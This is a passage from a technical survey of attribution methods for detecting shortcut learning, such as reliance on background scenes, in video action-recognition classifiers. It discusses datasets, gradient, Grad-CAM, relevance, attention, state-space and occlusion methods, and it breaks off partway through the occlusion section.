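# Attribution methods for detecting shortcut learning in video classifiers

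## What a shortcut in a video classifier is

A video classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a short clip one label from a fixed list, such as "playing violin" or "golf swing". Shortcut learning occurs when the classifier learns a rule that gives the right label on the test clips but has little to do with the action. For example, if nearly all the golf swings in the collection happen on golf courses, the classifier could label them correctly by detecting grass. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a clip contributed to the classifier's output. Researchers use them to look for shortcuts, reasoning that if a classifier relies on the grass, a map of these contributions should mark the grass.

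### Clips, scores and datasets

A clip x is an array of T × H × W × 3 numbers, because it has T frames, each frame has H rows and W columns of pixels, and each pixel has three colour values. The average clip in the UCF101 collection (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) lasts 7.21 seconds at 25 frames per second and 320 × 240 pixels, which comes to about 180 frames and more than 41 million numbers. Classifiers rarely take a whole clip as input. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) examines action recognition models that take between four and 32 frames.

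The classifier is a function f that turns x into K numbers z₁, …, z_K, one for each class. These scores are the logits. The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

An attribution method usually explains one of these numbers, say the logit for "golf swing".

The usual task is action recognition, which means naming what the person in the clip is doing. Four datasets recur in the literature:

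- HMDB51 had 6,766 clips from films and the web in 51 classes when Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *HMDB*; the official download page, Serre Lab's *HMDB51*, now lists 6,849.
- UCF101 has 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 classes.
- Kinetics, from Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, began with 306,245 clips of about ten seconds in 400 classes, each from a different YouTube video, and had grown to 700 classes by the edition that Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*.
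- Something-Something, from Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, has 108,499 clips that crowdworkers filmed to fit 174 templates such as "dropping something into something".

Goyal and colleagues observed that in the older collections, a single frame is often enough to predict a video's label fairly accurately, so they chose label templates that name a physical event and let the crowdworkers pick the objects.

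### The definition

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same distribution, which is what an ordinary benchmark tests, but fails on systematically different data where the intended rule would still work. The paper's example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In its training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, so position predicts the label as well as shape does. The network does well on new images with the same layout but drops to random guessing when position no longer predicts the label.

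*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes input features that are relevant to solving a task as intended from those that are not. Any correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

A spurious cue is a feature of a video clip that correlates with the label in the data but is not part of what the label means. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the benchmark because such a cue accompanies the label, and that fails when the cue no longer agrees with the label. The match rate is the share of clips in which the cue agrees with the label.

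The usual test score doesn't reveal whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose a test set has 1,000 clips, half of golf swings and half of baseball pitches, and the scene matches the action in 950 of them. In the other 50, people swing golf clubs on baseball fields or pitch baseballs on fairways. A classifier that uses only the scene gets those 50 wrong and scores 95%. A classifier that uses only the movement and makes 50 mistakes spread over the whole set gets the same score.

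| Classifier | 950 clips where scene and action agree | 50 clips where they conflict | All 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene only | 950 correct (100%) | 0 correct (0%) | 95% |
| Movement only | 902 correct (94.9%) | 48 correct (96%) | 95% |

Overall accuracy is a weighted average, m × A_agree + (1 − m) × A_conflict, where m is the match rate. When m is 0.95, raising accuracy on the conflicting clips from 0% to 100% adds only five points to the total. At a match rate of 100%, there are no conflicting clips, and collecting more test data of the same kind doesn't help. A conflict test, which scores the 50 conflicting clips separately, exposes the difference. But someone must first suspect the scene and sort the clips by it, so the test can't detect a cue that nobody has thought of.

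### Kinds of cue

The broadest division is between static and dynamic cues. Kowal and colleagues call information static if it comes from single frames and dynamic if it comes only from considering several. Dynamic information includes more than motion, since a stationary flashing light also changes from frame to frame. Researchers say a model has static bias when it relies too heavily on static cues, and background bias when the cue is the background (*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, 2025).

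A static cue is not necessarily spurious. Kinetics has separate classes for playing the trumpet and playing the violin, and the instrument, visible in almost any frame, distinguishes them. Posture is also static information, but it's hard to call it irrelevant to a sport. Kuehne and colleagues had people mark the joint positions in clips from UCF Sports, a small dataset of nine sports actions. The positions in single frames were enough to classify more than 98% of the clips correctly, against 11% by chance.

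Researchers have studied the background scene more than any other spurious cue. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) give the example of a person playing the violin on a baseball field, whom a model may label "playing baseball". They find that video language models, which answer questions about a clip in words, also tend to rely on the background, as ordinary classifiers do.

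Removing the background from a clip still leaves static cues in the person's appearance. *ALBAR* (2025) tests for background and foreground cues separately. One test replaces the background of a clip. The other repeats a single frame of the result, which removes all motion, so a classifier that still names the action must be relying on how the foreground looks. Clothing can also be a shortcut in UCF101, which divides each class into 25 groups of four to seven clips that share features such as the background or the actors. One video supplied seven clips of the same person brushing their hair. If clips from one group land in both the training set and the test set, a classifier may be able to identify the action from a shirt. Soomro and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups for testing for this sort of reason.

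Objects that tend to accompany an action are a third source of shortcuts. *InstrAct* (2026) cites Hendricks and Nematzadeh, who found that models matching still images with text tend to interpret verbs from the objects in the picture, and much less from the relations between them. Kinetics offers some protection against this, since a model can't tell "dribbling basketball" from "dunking basketball" by the presence of a ball.

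The timing of a clip can be a cue to its label. Clips in UCF101 run from 1.06 to 71.04 seconds. If some actions come in longer clips than others, and a model samples a fixed number of evenly spaced frames from each clip, then the gap between frames can help predict the label. The order of frames could also be a cue if, say, editors tended to open one kind of clip with a title card. The recording process can leave cues too. All UCF101 clips have the same frame rate, resolution and codec, so differences in these can't serve as cues, but the dataset includes sound only for the 51 classes that were added to an older set of 50. A model with access to the audio could tell new classes from old by whether a clip has sound. Further experiments are needed to find out whether any model uses these cues.

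Cues also differ in origin. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation world-induced if it also holds outside the dataset, like snow under skiers, and sampling-induced if data collection created it, like the missing soundtracks. Researchers sometimes create sampling-induced correlations on purpose by planting a cue. Kinetics may have some of both kinds. Its makers located the action in each YouTube video by running image classifiers on single frames and cutting a clip around the strongest responses. This procedure plausibly favours moments when the action is recognisable from a still image.

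### Is water a spurious cue for swimming?

Swimming is a hard case for any definition of a spurious cue. Kuehne and colleagues remark that it always happens in water, so water fills the background of nearly every video with that label, and a classifier could recognize many of them from the water alone. Yet water is plausibly part of what "swimming" means, since someone who makes the strokes on a carpet is only miming it.

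Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. In the 2024 survey's example, the background is a spurious feature if the aim is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by the look of the bird, but it is the relevant feature if the aim is to classify the habitat. Similarly, a classifier can properly use water as one of several cues for swimming, but labeling every video that contains water as swimming is a shortcut, because it will fail on an empty pool or an angler standing in a river. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same error in image classifiers that in effect treat texture, an important attribute of an object, as the object's whole definition.

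How useful a cue is also depends on the list of classes. UCF101 has separate classes for breaststroke, front crawl, surfing, rafting and kayaking. Water narrows the choice to classes like these but doesn't help tell them apart. Kay and colleagues give different types of swimming as their example of actions that need temporal reasoning to distinguish. Lane ropes and blue tiles are spurious cues in any case, since people also swim in lakes.

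An attribution map could highlight the pool in much the same way in all of these cases. The map estimates where the classifier's evidence came from, but a person has to judge whether that evidence is legitimate for the label.

### Present, encoded, used, harmful

The statement that a model "has a background bias" can stand for any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim about a cue is that it is present in the data, meaning that it predicts the label. This can be tested without the model suspected of using the shortcut. Kuehne and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a coarse description of scene layout, computed from three frames of each clip, and compared it with one trained on standard local features of shape and motion. The scene-layout classifier scored higher on UCF Sports (60.0% versus 58.6%) but lower on HMDB51 (13.4% versus 20.2%). These results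 show how well scene layout predicts the labels in each dataset, but not what another network has learned from that data.

A stronger claim is that the model encodes the cue, so that its internal values vary with it. Kowal and colleagues measured this for static and dynamic information in general. They made pairs of clips that share their static content but differ in dynamics, by shuffling the frames, and pairs that share their dynamics but differ in colour and texture, by restyling the video. For each internal channel i they then computed the correlation between its values on the two members of a pair, across many pairs:

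s_i = Cov(z₁(i), z₂(i)) / √(Var(z₁(i)) × Var(z₂(i)))

Here z₁(i) and z₂(i) are the channel's average activations on the two clips. A channel counts as static if s_i is above 0.5 for the static pairs and below 0.5 for the dynamic pairs. Nearly all the single-stream networks that Kowal and colleagues tested after training on Kinetics were heavily static in their last layer. The measure doesn't fully separate static from dynamic information, because shape belongs to both. As they note in their extended version, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), perceiving an object's motion also reveals something about its outline. Nor does the network necessarily use the information a channel encodes. Even a channel that tracks the scene perfectly affects no decision if the final layer gives it the same weight for every class.

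The model uses the cue if its output changes when the cue changes and the rest of the clip stays the same. A model can use a cue without making errors. Suppose a classifier scores the earlier golf and baseball clips as 1.2 × movement + 1.0 × scene, where each term is +1 for golf and −1 for baseball, and a positive total means golf. When both terms indicate golf, the total is 2.2. For a golf swing on a baseball field, it is 0.2, which is still positive. This classifier labels all 1,000 clips correctly, and the scene supplies nearly half its score on most of them. An attribution map that marked the scene would be right about the model, even though the model makes no errors on the test set. But if motion blur weakens the movement term from 1 to 0.8, the total for the golf swing on a baseball field falls to −0.04, and the classifier labels it baseball.

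Whether relying on a cue does harm depends on where the model will be used. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on people cut out from their backgrounds, its accuracy on a 50-class subset of Kinetics fell from 49.93% to 23.46%, but its accuracy on clips with mismatched backgrounds rose. The background was therefore useful on Kinetics itself. A cue can also be present without visibly harming accuracy. In a preliminary check of gender balance in Kinetics, Kay and colleagues found classes in which one gender dominates, but little evidence that the imbalance hurt the classifier. For example, most of the poker players are men, but the classifier labelled every clip of women playing poker correctly.

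Attribution can provide evidence about which features a classifier uses, but it cannot show by itself that using them is harmful. Interest in using attribution to find shortcuts goes back to a case in still images.

### The horse watermark

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that pools statistics of small image patches into one long vector. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the true examples above the rest, was nearly equal for horses, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

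They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. The network's relevance fell on the horse, but the Fisher vector model's fell almost entirely on the bottom left corner of the picture, where they looked closely and found a copyright tag.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) followed up the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, whose title refers to a horse that seemed to answer questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag. The relevance map had suggested that the Fisher vector model used the tag, and editing the images proved it. The model no longer recognised a horse after the tag was removed, and it classified a sports car in a meadow as a horse when the tag was pasted onto the picture.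 The test photographs came from the same collection and carried the same tags, so the test score did not reveal the problem, and the artefact went unnoticed for years.

This made attribution a candidate for detecting shortcuts, because it had revealed a cue that nobody had thought to look for. But the finding is weak evidence that attribution detects shortcuts in general. No one knew beforehand how many spurious cues the two models used, so no one can say what fraction the maps revealed. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed at least one when they looked through relevance maps for all 20 classes: the neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image. They found this only when they grouped the maps by computer. It is even harder to notice when a map marks something the model does not use, because a highlighted watermark looks convincing whether or not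 the model relies on it. Tests built to measure bias can also contain shortcuts, and *ALBAR* reports one in an earlier protocol for UCF101.

Evaluating a shortcut detector requires at least one model known to use a given cue and one known not to, and ordinary benchmarks provide neither. Without such models, we can't tell whether a method that exposed a watermark in photographs of horses can also find a shortcut in a video.

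## Attribution from gradients, activations and relevance

Researchers made the relevance maps that exposed the horse watermark by running the classifier on an input and working backwards from the logit for "horse", through the network's weights and activations, to the pixels. Several families of methods do this for video, and they differ in what a score means and how finely it resolves space and time. Fine resolution matters if the suspected cue is a small logo or lasts for only three frames.

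### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest map is the gradient of the class score S with respect to the input x:

E_grad(x) = ∂S/∂x

A gradient map gives the rate at which the score would change with a slight change in each colour value of each pixel in each frame. The map has the same shape as the clip, so its resolution is one pixel in space and one frame in time. But it only describes small changes, which leads to a problem called saturation. If the score for a golf course is already so high that slightly less green makes no difference, the gradient on the grass is close to zero, even though removing the grass altogether might change the prediction.

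One remedy is to multiply the gradient by the input. Another is integrated gradients, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write as

E_IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Here x̄ is a baseline that stands for the absence of the features, usually all zeros, which for a video with unscaled pixel values is a black clip. The method averages each pixel's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real clip, then multiplies it by the total change in that pixel. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), the difference in class score between the clip and the baseline. The resolution is again one pixel and one frame. A pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero however much the network relies on it, so integrated gradients with a black baseline can't mark a black border.

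Suppose a toy classifier scores "playing tennis" as f = xy, where x is 1 if a racket is visible and y is 1 if an arm swings. In a clip with both, f = 1. The gradient is y = 1 for the racket and x = 1 for the arm. These add up to 2, twice the output, so they are sensitivities and can't be shares of the score. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the clip. Both inputs equal α on this line, where α rises from 0 to 1, so both gradients also equal α and average 1/2. The racket and the arm therefore get 1/2 each, which adds up to the output.

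Now take a second classifier, g = (x² + y²)/2, in which the racket and the arm contribute separately.

| Classifier | Gradient (racket, arm) | Integrated gradients (racket, arm) | Output with both | Output with racket only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = xy | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| g = (x² + y²)/2 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each method produces the same map for f and g, but g gives a racket lying on a bench half its tennis score, while f gives it zero. The classifiers differ in how their inputs interact, which neither method's map shows. The mixed derivative ∂²/∂x∂y is 1 for f and 0 for g. Telling the classifiers apart requires removing the arm movement and checking the output.

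### Grad-CAM on video

Grad-CAM uses the network's internal activations instead of its pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over its input, and each filter k produces a grid of activations A^k, called a feature map. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and computes

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The weight α_k is the gradient of the class score averaged over the grid's Z cells. A cell scores highly if filters that raise the class score are active there. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map omits evidence against the class.

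Video networks with 3D convolutions slide their filters over time as well as space, so their feature maps also have a time index t. *Saliency Tubes*, from 2019, was an early method for mapping the regions and moments that such networks find informative. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, adapted Grad-CAM by giving each filter a separate weight at each time step:

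L_ijt = Σ_k w_kt A^k_ijt, where w_kt = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ijt

The main drawback of heatmaps computed from a network's last block is their low resolution. In I3D, a 3D network, pooling and strided filters reduce L frames to L/8 time steps by the last block, so a 16-frame clip has only two. Software stretches the map back to 16 frames, and the heatmap plays smoothly, but it still holds only two separate measurements in time. A title card in the first frame and a hand movement in the sixth would fall into the same one. Spatial resolution also drops. If a network shrinks a 224 × 224 frame to a 7 × 7 grid, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, which is larger than many logos.

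Mänttäri and colleagues reduced the strides in two layers to get L/2 time steps, or eight for a 16-frame clip, and trained this version from scratch. An auditor examining someone else's released model can't do this, because changing the strides changes the model. Finer steps also don't isolate single frames, since each activation still depends on neighbouring frames through the convolutions.

In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied Grad-CAM to a Video Swin Transformer trained on Kinetics-400, for the class "playing tennis". In one clip, the map marked the moving rackets. In another, it marked the court and not the players. They present the second map as a limitation of Grad-CAM, but it could equally be correct, because the model may have used the court. They didn't test this by changing the court, so their example doesn't show whether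 the method failed or the model learned a shortcut. They also point out that picking something up and putting it down can show the same frames in opposite order. Finally, they note that someone has to inspect Grad-CAM maps clip by clip before drawing any conclusion about a class.

An alternative, Video-TCAV, starts from a concept that a person defines with example clips, such as a moving racket. It finds the direction in the network's activations that separates those clips from random ones, then measures how sensitive the network is to that direction. In the last layer tested, moving versions of the tennis concepts mattered far more than still versions, though the method doesn't show where in a given clip the concept appears.

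Grad-CAM is still in use. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026), a paper on explaining video models through named concepts, describes extending it along the time axis as a common strategy.

### Appearance and motion in one map

Even a map with perfect resolution in time would not show whether a region mattered for its appearance or its motion. *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019) points out that a 3D network learns features of both, but people view its explanation as a series of still images. If the map marks an arm in frame 8, either the arm's shape or its displacement since frame 7 may have mattered.

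Integrated gradients can give the same scores for a motion detector and an appearance detector. Let p₁ and p₂ be the brightness of the same pixel in two successive frames. The motion detector computes p₂ − p₁, and the appearance detector computes p₂ alone. When a bright object arrives, p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, so both detectors output 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give the first frame a score of 0 and the second a score of 1 for both detectors. If the object had been there all along, however, the motion detector would output 0 and the appearance detector would still output 1. The plain gradient distinguishes the detectors in this example, because its values for the two frames are −1 and 1 for the motion detector and 0 and 1 for the appearance detector, but only if the viewer keeps the signs and compares frames pixel by pixel.

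This can hide what the network relies on most. When Mänttäri and colleagues played the Something-Something clips backwards, I3D's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.43 to 0.09. The network clearly depended on temporal direction, but a Grad-CAM map cannot show this. Some researchers have tried to produce separate spatial and temporal maps.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse example, passes the class score backwards one layer at a time. If unit j in one layer has relevance R_j, the units i that feed it receive shares in proportion to what they contributed:

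R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_i′ a_i′ w_i′j) R_j

Here a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ij is the weight from i to j. Suppose unit j has relevance 1 and two inputs, one with activation 2 and weight 0.3, the other with activation 1 and weight 0.2. The inputs contributed 0.6 and 0.2, so they receive relevance 0.75 and 0.25. Each layer passes on the relevance it receives, so the pixels' shares add up to the class score, apart from any relevance that goes to bias terms or that some variants of the rule absorb. Relevance traced back to the input has a resolution of one pixel and one frame, though many researchers stop at a coarser layer before reaching the input.

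In networks that use only ReLU units and have no bias terms, one common variant of relevance propagation gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input, as Adebayo and colleagues note. Relevance propagation also doesn't settle how to divide credit between the racket and the arm. For f = xy, shares of 1/2 and 1/2 meet the requirement of adding up to 1, but so do shares of 1 and 0, so the choice between them is a convention. Transformers and other recent video networks multiply internal signals in many places, and relevance rules for them need such conventions.

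*Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models* (2022) adds up the relevance of all the pixels in a frame to get one score per frame. Under the basic rule, a pixel with high relevance may support every class and not just the predicted one, so the paper also uses a contrastive map, which aims to cancel the relevance that other classes share.

Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017), in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, had already tried a contrastive version on video. Their propagation rule uses only positive weights and normalises the result over all frames together, so more relevance in one frame means less in the others. The contrastive version subtracts a second map, made by reversing the signs of the final layer's weights. Their classifier, an image network followed by a recurrent network, reached 83.3% accuracy on UCF101. They tested the maps on about 3,000 clips with boxes drawn around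 the person performing the action. The highest point of the map fell inside the box in 61.5% of annotated frames for the ordinary version and 39.1% for the contrastive version.

The examples suggest why, since the contrastive map for "surfing" marked the waves and the one for "basketball dunk" marked the hoop. Bargal and colleagues argue that these features distinguish the classes, whereas a standing person appears in many of them. If they are right, the contrastive maps scored lower on the box test because they were better at revealing a possible shortcut. However, they offer no direct evidence that the classifier depended on the waves.

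### Attention maps for video transformers

A video transformer cuts each frame into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. In an attention layer, every token collects information from the others as a weighted average. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The network already computes them, so making an attribution map from them takes almost no extra computation.

*STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024) averages the last layer's attention weights over its heads (parallel sets of weights). This gives a score for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, so each 224 × 224 input frame has a grid of 196 scores. Averaging a frame's patch scores gives a score for the whole frame. Because the raw maps flickered and spread over whole frames, Wang and Liu set to zero every score below the frame's mean plus one standard deviation.

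They tested the method on 12,000 clips using TimeSformer, a transformer with 78.0% accuracy on Kinetics-400. Computing a map took 0.16 seconds, compared with 5.59 for SHAP and 46.83 for LIME, two methods that rerun a model on many altered inputs. The method is clearly faster, but the evidence for its accuracy is weaker. Their faithfulness score rose from 0.190 for raw attention to 0.844 after thresholding. Their formula defines the score as 1 minus the average change in the prediction after they mask the marked regions, so a high value means that masking changed little, but they interpret it as a large change. Unless the formula is a misprint, the higher score is evidence against the method. A second measure, the rank correlation between the share of the clip masked and the drop in the predicted probability, rose from 0.496 to 0.850. But masking more of a clip would tend to lower the probability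 in almost any order.

Attention weights also have two limits that thresholding can't remove. They don't depend on which class is being explained, so they can't show why a model chose tennis over badminton. They also show how much a token draws on a patch, but not whether the information from that patch changes the class score.

Later methods bring the class in through gradients. *Emoception* (2026), a study of emotional arousal in video-game players, takes this route for the transformer ViViT, because adapting relevance propagation directly would be prohibitively expensive. Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues (2026), in *SoccerLens*, give a version for models that attend to space and time in separate steps. For each attention matrix A, they compute

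Ā = mean over heads of ReLU(∂S/∂A ⊙ A)

which keeps only those connections whose strengthening would raise the class score. They start with an identity matrix R and update it at each layer by R ← R + ĀR, so that R accumulates the indirect routes from patch to patch. A similar matrix for time gives each frame a weight, and they multiply each frame's spatial map by it. The result has one score per patch per frame, which they enlarge to the size of the frame.

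Elsharkawi and colleagues applied this to three models on 200 football clips, each with 30 frames taken one second apart. Annotators had drawn boxes around the relevant players, cards and other cues. At most 39.17% of a model's attribution fell inside the boxes, even counting loosely related cues. They conclude that the models rely on shortcuts such as broadcast graphics. However, an inaccurate attribution map would give the same result, and they had no model with a known shortcut to check the maps against.

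In the same study, SigLIP's marked frames overlapped best with the annotated ones, at 28.67% against about 15% for the two football models. But SigLIP classified only 7.5% of the clips correctly, roughly what random guessing among 13 events would achieve, while the football models reached 62.5% and 66.0%. Overlap with the frames that people consider relevant is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can use them.

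### State-space models and READ

State-space models such as VideoMamba don't compute attention weights. They process tokens in sequence and carry a running state, which in simplified form is

h_s = a_s h_{s−1} + b_s u_s

where u_s is the input at step s, b_s controls how much of it enters the state and a_s controls how much of the old state survives. The classifier reads the state at the end. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, use the fact that, once a clip has fixed all the coefficients, the final state is a plain sum with one term per token. If every a_s is 0.5, every b_s is 1 and three inputs of 1 arrive in turn, the final state is 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75, and the three terms are the contributions of the three inputs.

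READ computes these terms in each block of the network and projects them onto a direction that represents the target class. It corrects for a small convolution before the scan, which would otherwise shift the map by about one patch, and gives less weight to patches on which different parts of the network disagree. Each patch in each frame gets a signed score, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. The sum is exact within a block, but the link from a block to the final logit is an approximation because later blocks transform the output of earlier ones. READ needs one forward pass and no backward pass. On the mid-sized of three VideoMamba models, a map took 88 milliseconds, including classification, compared with 994 for integrated gradients and 97 for an optimised version of MambaLRP, which adapts relevance propagation to these models.

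Trędowicz and colleagues compared the methods on 300 Something-Something clips with boxes around the hands and objects. The pointing metric is the share of frames in which the highest attribution score falls inside a box. The overlap metric compares the top quarter of the scores with the boxes, and the energy metric is the share of positive attribution inside them. Layer-CAM is closely related to Grad-CAM.

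| Map | Pointing | Overlap | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Fixed map of the frame's centre | 0.70 | 0.32 | not measured |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

MambaLRP scores best on pointing and overlap, and READ scores best on energy. This holds for the smaller and larger models. A fixed blob in the middle of the frame, which uses neither the clip nor the model, matches integrated gradients on pointing and beats that method on overlap, because people tend to film the object in the centre. The box-based scores (pointing, overlap and energy) would also penalise an accurate map if the model relied on something outside the boxes. Deletion and insertion scores track how the prediction changes as parts of the clip are removed or restored. On these, MambaLRP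 ranked first when the parts were regions of space, but the ranking for parts in time varied with the dataset and model size.

Attribution scores can also mislead across time. VideoMamba scans each clip in both directions, and the classifier reads the backward scan just after the first frame has entered it, so the first frame has decayed least, like the last input in the sum above. Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often each method gave its highest frame score to the first of 16 frames in Kinetics clips, which would happen 6.2% of the time by chance. On the mid-sized model, Layer-CAM did so 86.7% of the time, MambaLRP 67.0%, READ 28.0% and integrated gradients 14.7%. MambaLRP's frame scores fell steadily from the first frame to the last even on clips of pure noise. Someone looking for shortcuts could easily mistake this pattern for evidence that the model relies on title cards.

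The maps may be correct to emphasize the first frame, though, because the decay is part of the model and may give that frame more influence. On Something-Something, MambaLRP put its peak on the first frame far more often than READ did (35.7% against 6.7%) but ranked frames better by the deletion and insertion test. For Layer-CAM, the preference for the first frame looks harmful. On COIN, a collection of instructional videos with marked steps, its peak fell inside the marked step in 17.7% of clips, compared with 44.3% for a random map.

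### Randomising the weights

A shortcut is something a network learns, so an attribution map that doesn't depend on the learned weights can't reveal one. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and measuring how much each method's maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. They used only still images (photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing).

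The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. (Saha and colleagues cite the similarity between maps from random and trained networks as a weakness of attribution methods in general, but Grad-CAM, the method they were criticising, had passed this test.) For integrated gradients, the result depends on how one compares the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, because the formula multiplies by the input, but the signs of the scores lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers changed.

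Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a single digit on an empty background, both a trained and a random network may respond to the digit because the picture contains nothing else, so similar maps don't show that the method ignores the weights. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks with two objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label. On one of these tasks, guided backpropagation passed the test, marking both objects for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network. They suspect that the test, when done carefully, is too weak to separate good methods from bad.

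*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) goes further and argues that the test favours noisy methods over clean ones. The usual similarity measure depends on the covariance between the maps from before and after randomisation. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero, so pure noise gets an almost perfect result. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't respond to it either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In the paper's experiments, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods under randomisation but clearly better when the researchers blurred the marked regions and measured the effect on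 the output.

Trędowicz and colleagues ran the check on video, randomising all the weights at once. On Something-Something with the mid-sized model, the absolute correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.01 for integrated gradients, 0.05 for MambaLRP and 0.06 for both Layer-CAM and READ. All four methods pass, which rules out the worst failure but doesn't explain why their box scores differ so much. Randomising all the weights avoids the problem of intact lower layers but leaves the objection about noise unresolved, since a map drawn at random each time would also pass.

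Changing the target class distinguishes the methods more clearly. The correlation between the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up was 0.71 for Layer-CAM, 0.70 for MambaLRP, 0.45 for READ and 0.32 for integrated gradients. A high correlation could still be right if the model uses the same evidence for both classes, as it might use water for both breaststroke and front crawl. When Trędowicz and colleagues compared the target class with a random one, the correlation dropped to about −0.09 for MambaLRP and −0.03 for READ, but stayed at 0.70 for Layer-CAM. Two random classes seldom share that much evidence, so much of what a Layer-CAM map marks on these models probably has little to do with the target class.

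## Occlusion and other methods that remove parts of a clip

The two tennis classifiers had identical gradient maps, and only a clip without the arm movement told them apart. Occlusion methods make such clips on purpose. They hide part of the input, run the classifier again and record how much the output changes. The occlusion score of a region R is

D_R = S(x) − S(x_R), with x_R = m × x + (1 − m) × v

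Here S is the class score, m is a mask that equals 0 inside the region and 1 elsewhere, and v is the fill (the replacement pixels). The region can be a patch of one frame, a tube through many frames, or a whole frame. If the probability of "golf swing" is 0.90 for the full clip and 0.55 with the grass hidden, the score for the grass is 0.35. A negative score means that hiding the region raises the class score.

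Occlusion needs only the classifier's output, so it works on any architecture and even on models whose weights are private. It is slow because every region requires another run.

### The mask and the fill

A clip of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels has 200,704 pixels, so hiding them one at a time would take 200,704 runs of the model. Hiding a single pixel also seldom changes the output much. Researchers therefore hide groups of pixels and give every pixel in a group the same score. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of forming the groups. A grid of blocks is simple but cuts across objects. Superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, follow the outlines of objects and can extend over several frames. With either method, a group much larger than a logo also hides the logo's surroundings, and a much smaller one may leave enough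 of the logo for the model to recognise.

Common fills are black, grey, the average colour, a blurred copy of the clip, a copy of a neighbouring frame, and inpainting, in which software generates a plausible background. Each removes some information and keeps the rest. A blurred fairway is still green, so a classifier that relies on colour may hardly respond to the blur. Copying a neighbouring frame removes motion but keeps the scene. Inpainting can remove a logo cleanly, but it will probably fill a hole in the middle of a fairway with more grass. A score near zero therefore shows only that the classifier did not need the information the fill removed.

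### Masks that follow motion

A fixed block works poorly on a moving target. If a player runs across the picture, a block that covers the player in the first frame covers empty court by the tenth. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, move the mask with the player:

1. Place anchor points at regular intervals over the first frame. A spacing of 8 pixels gives 196 anchors for a 112 × 112 frame.
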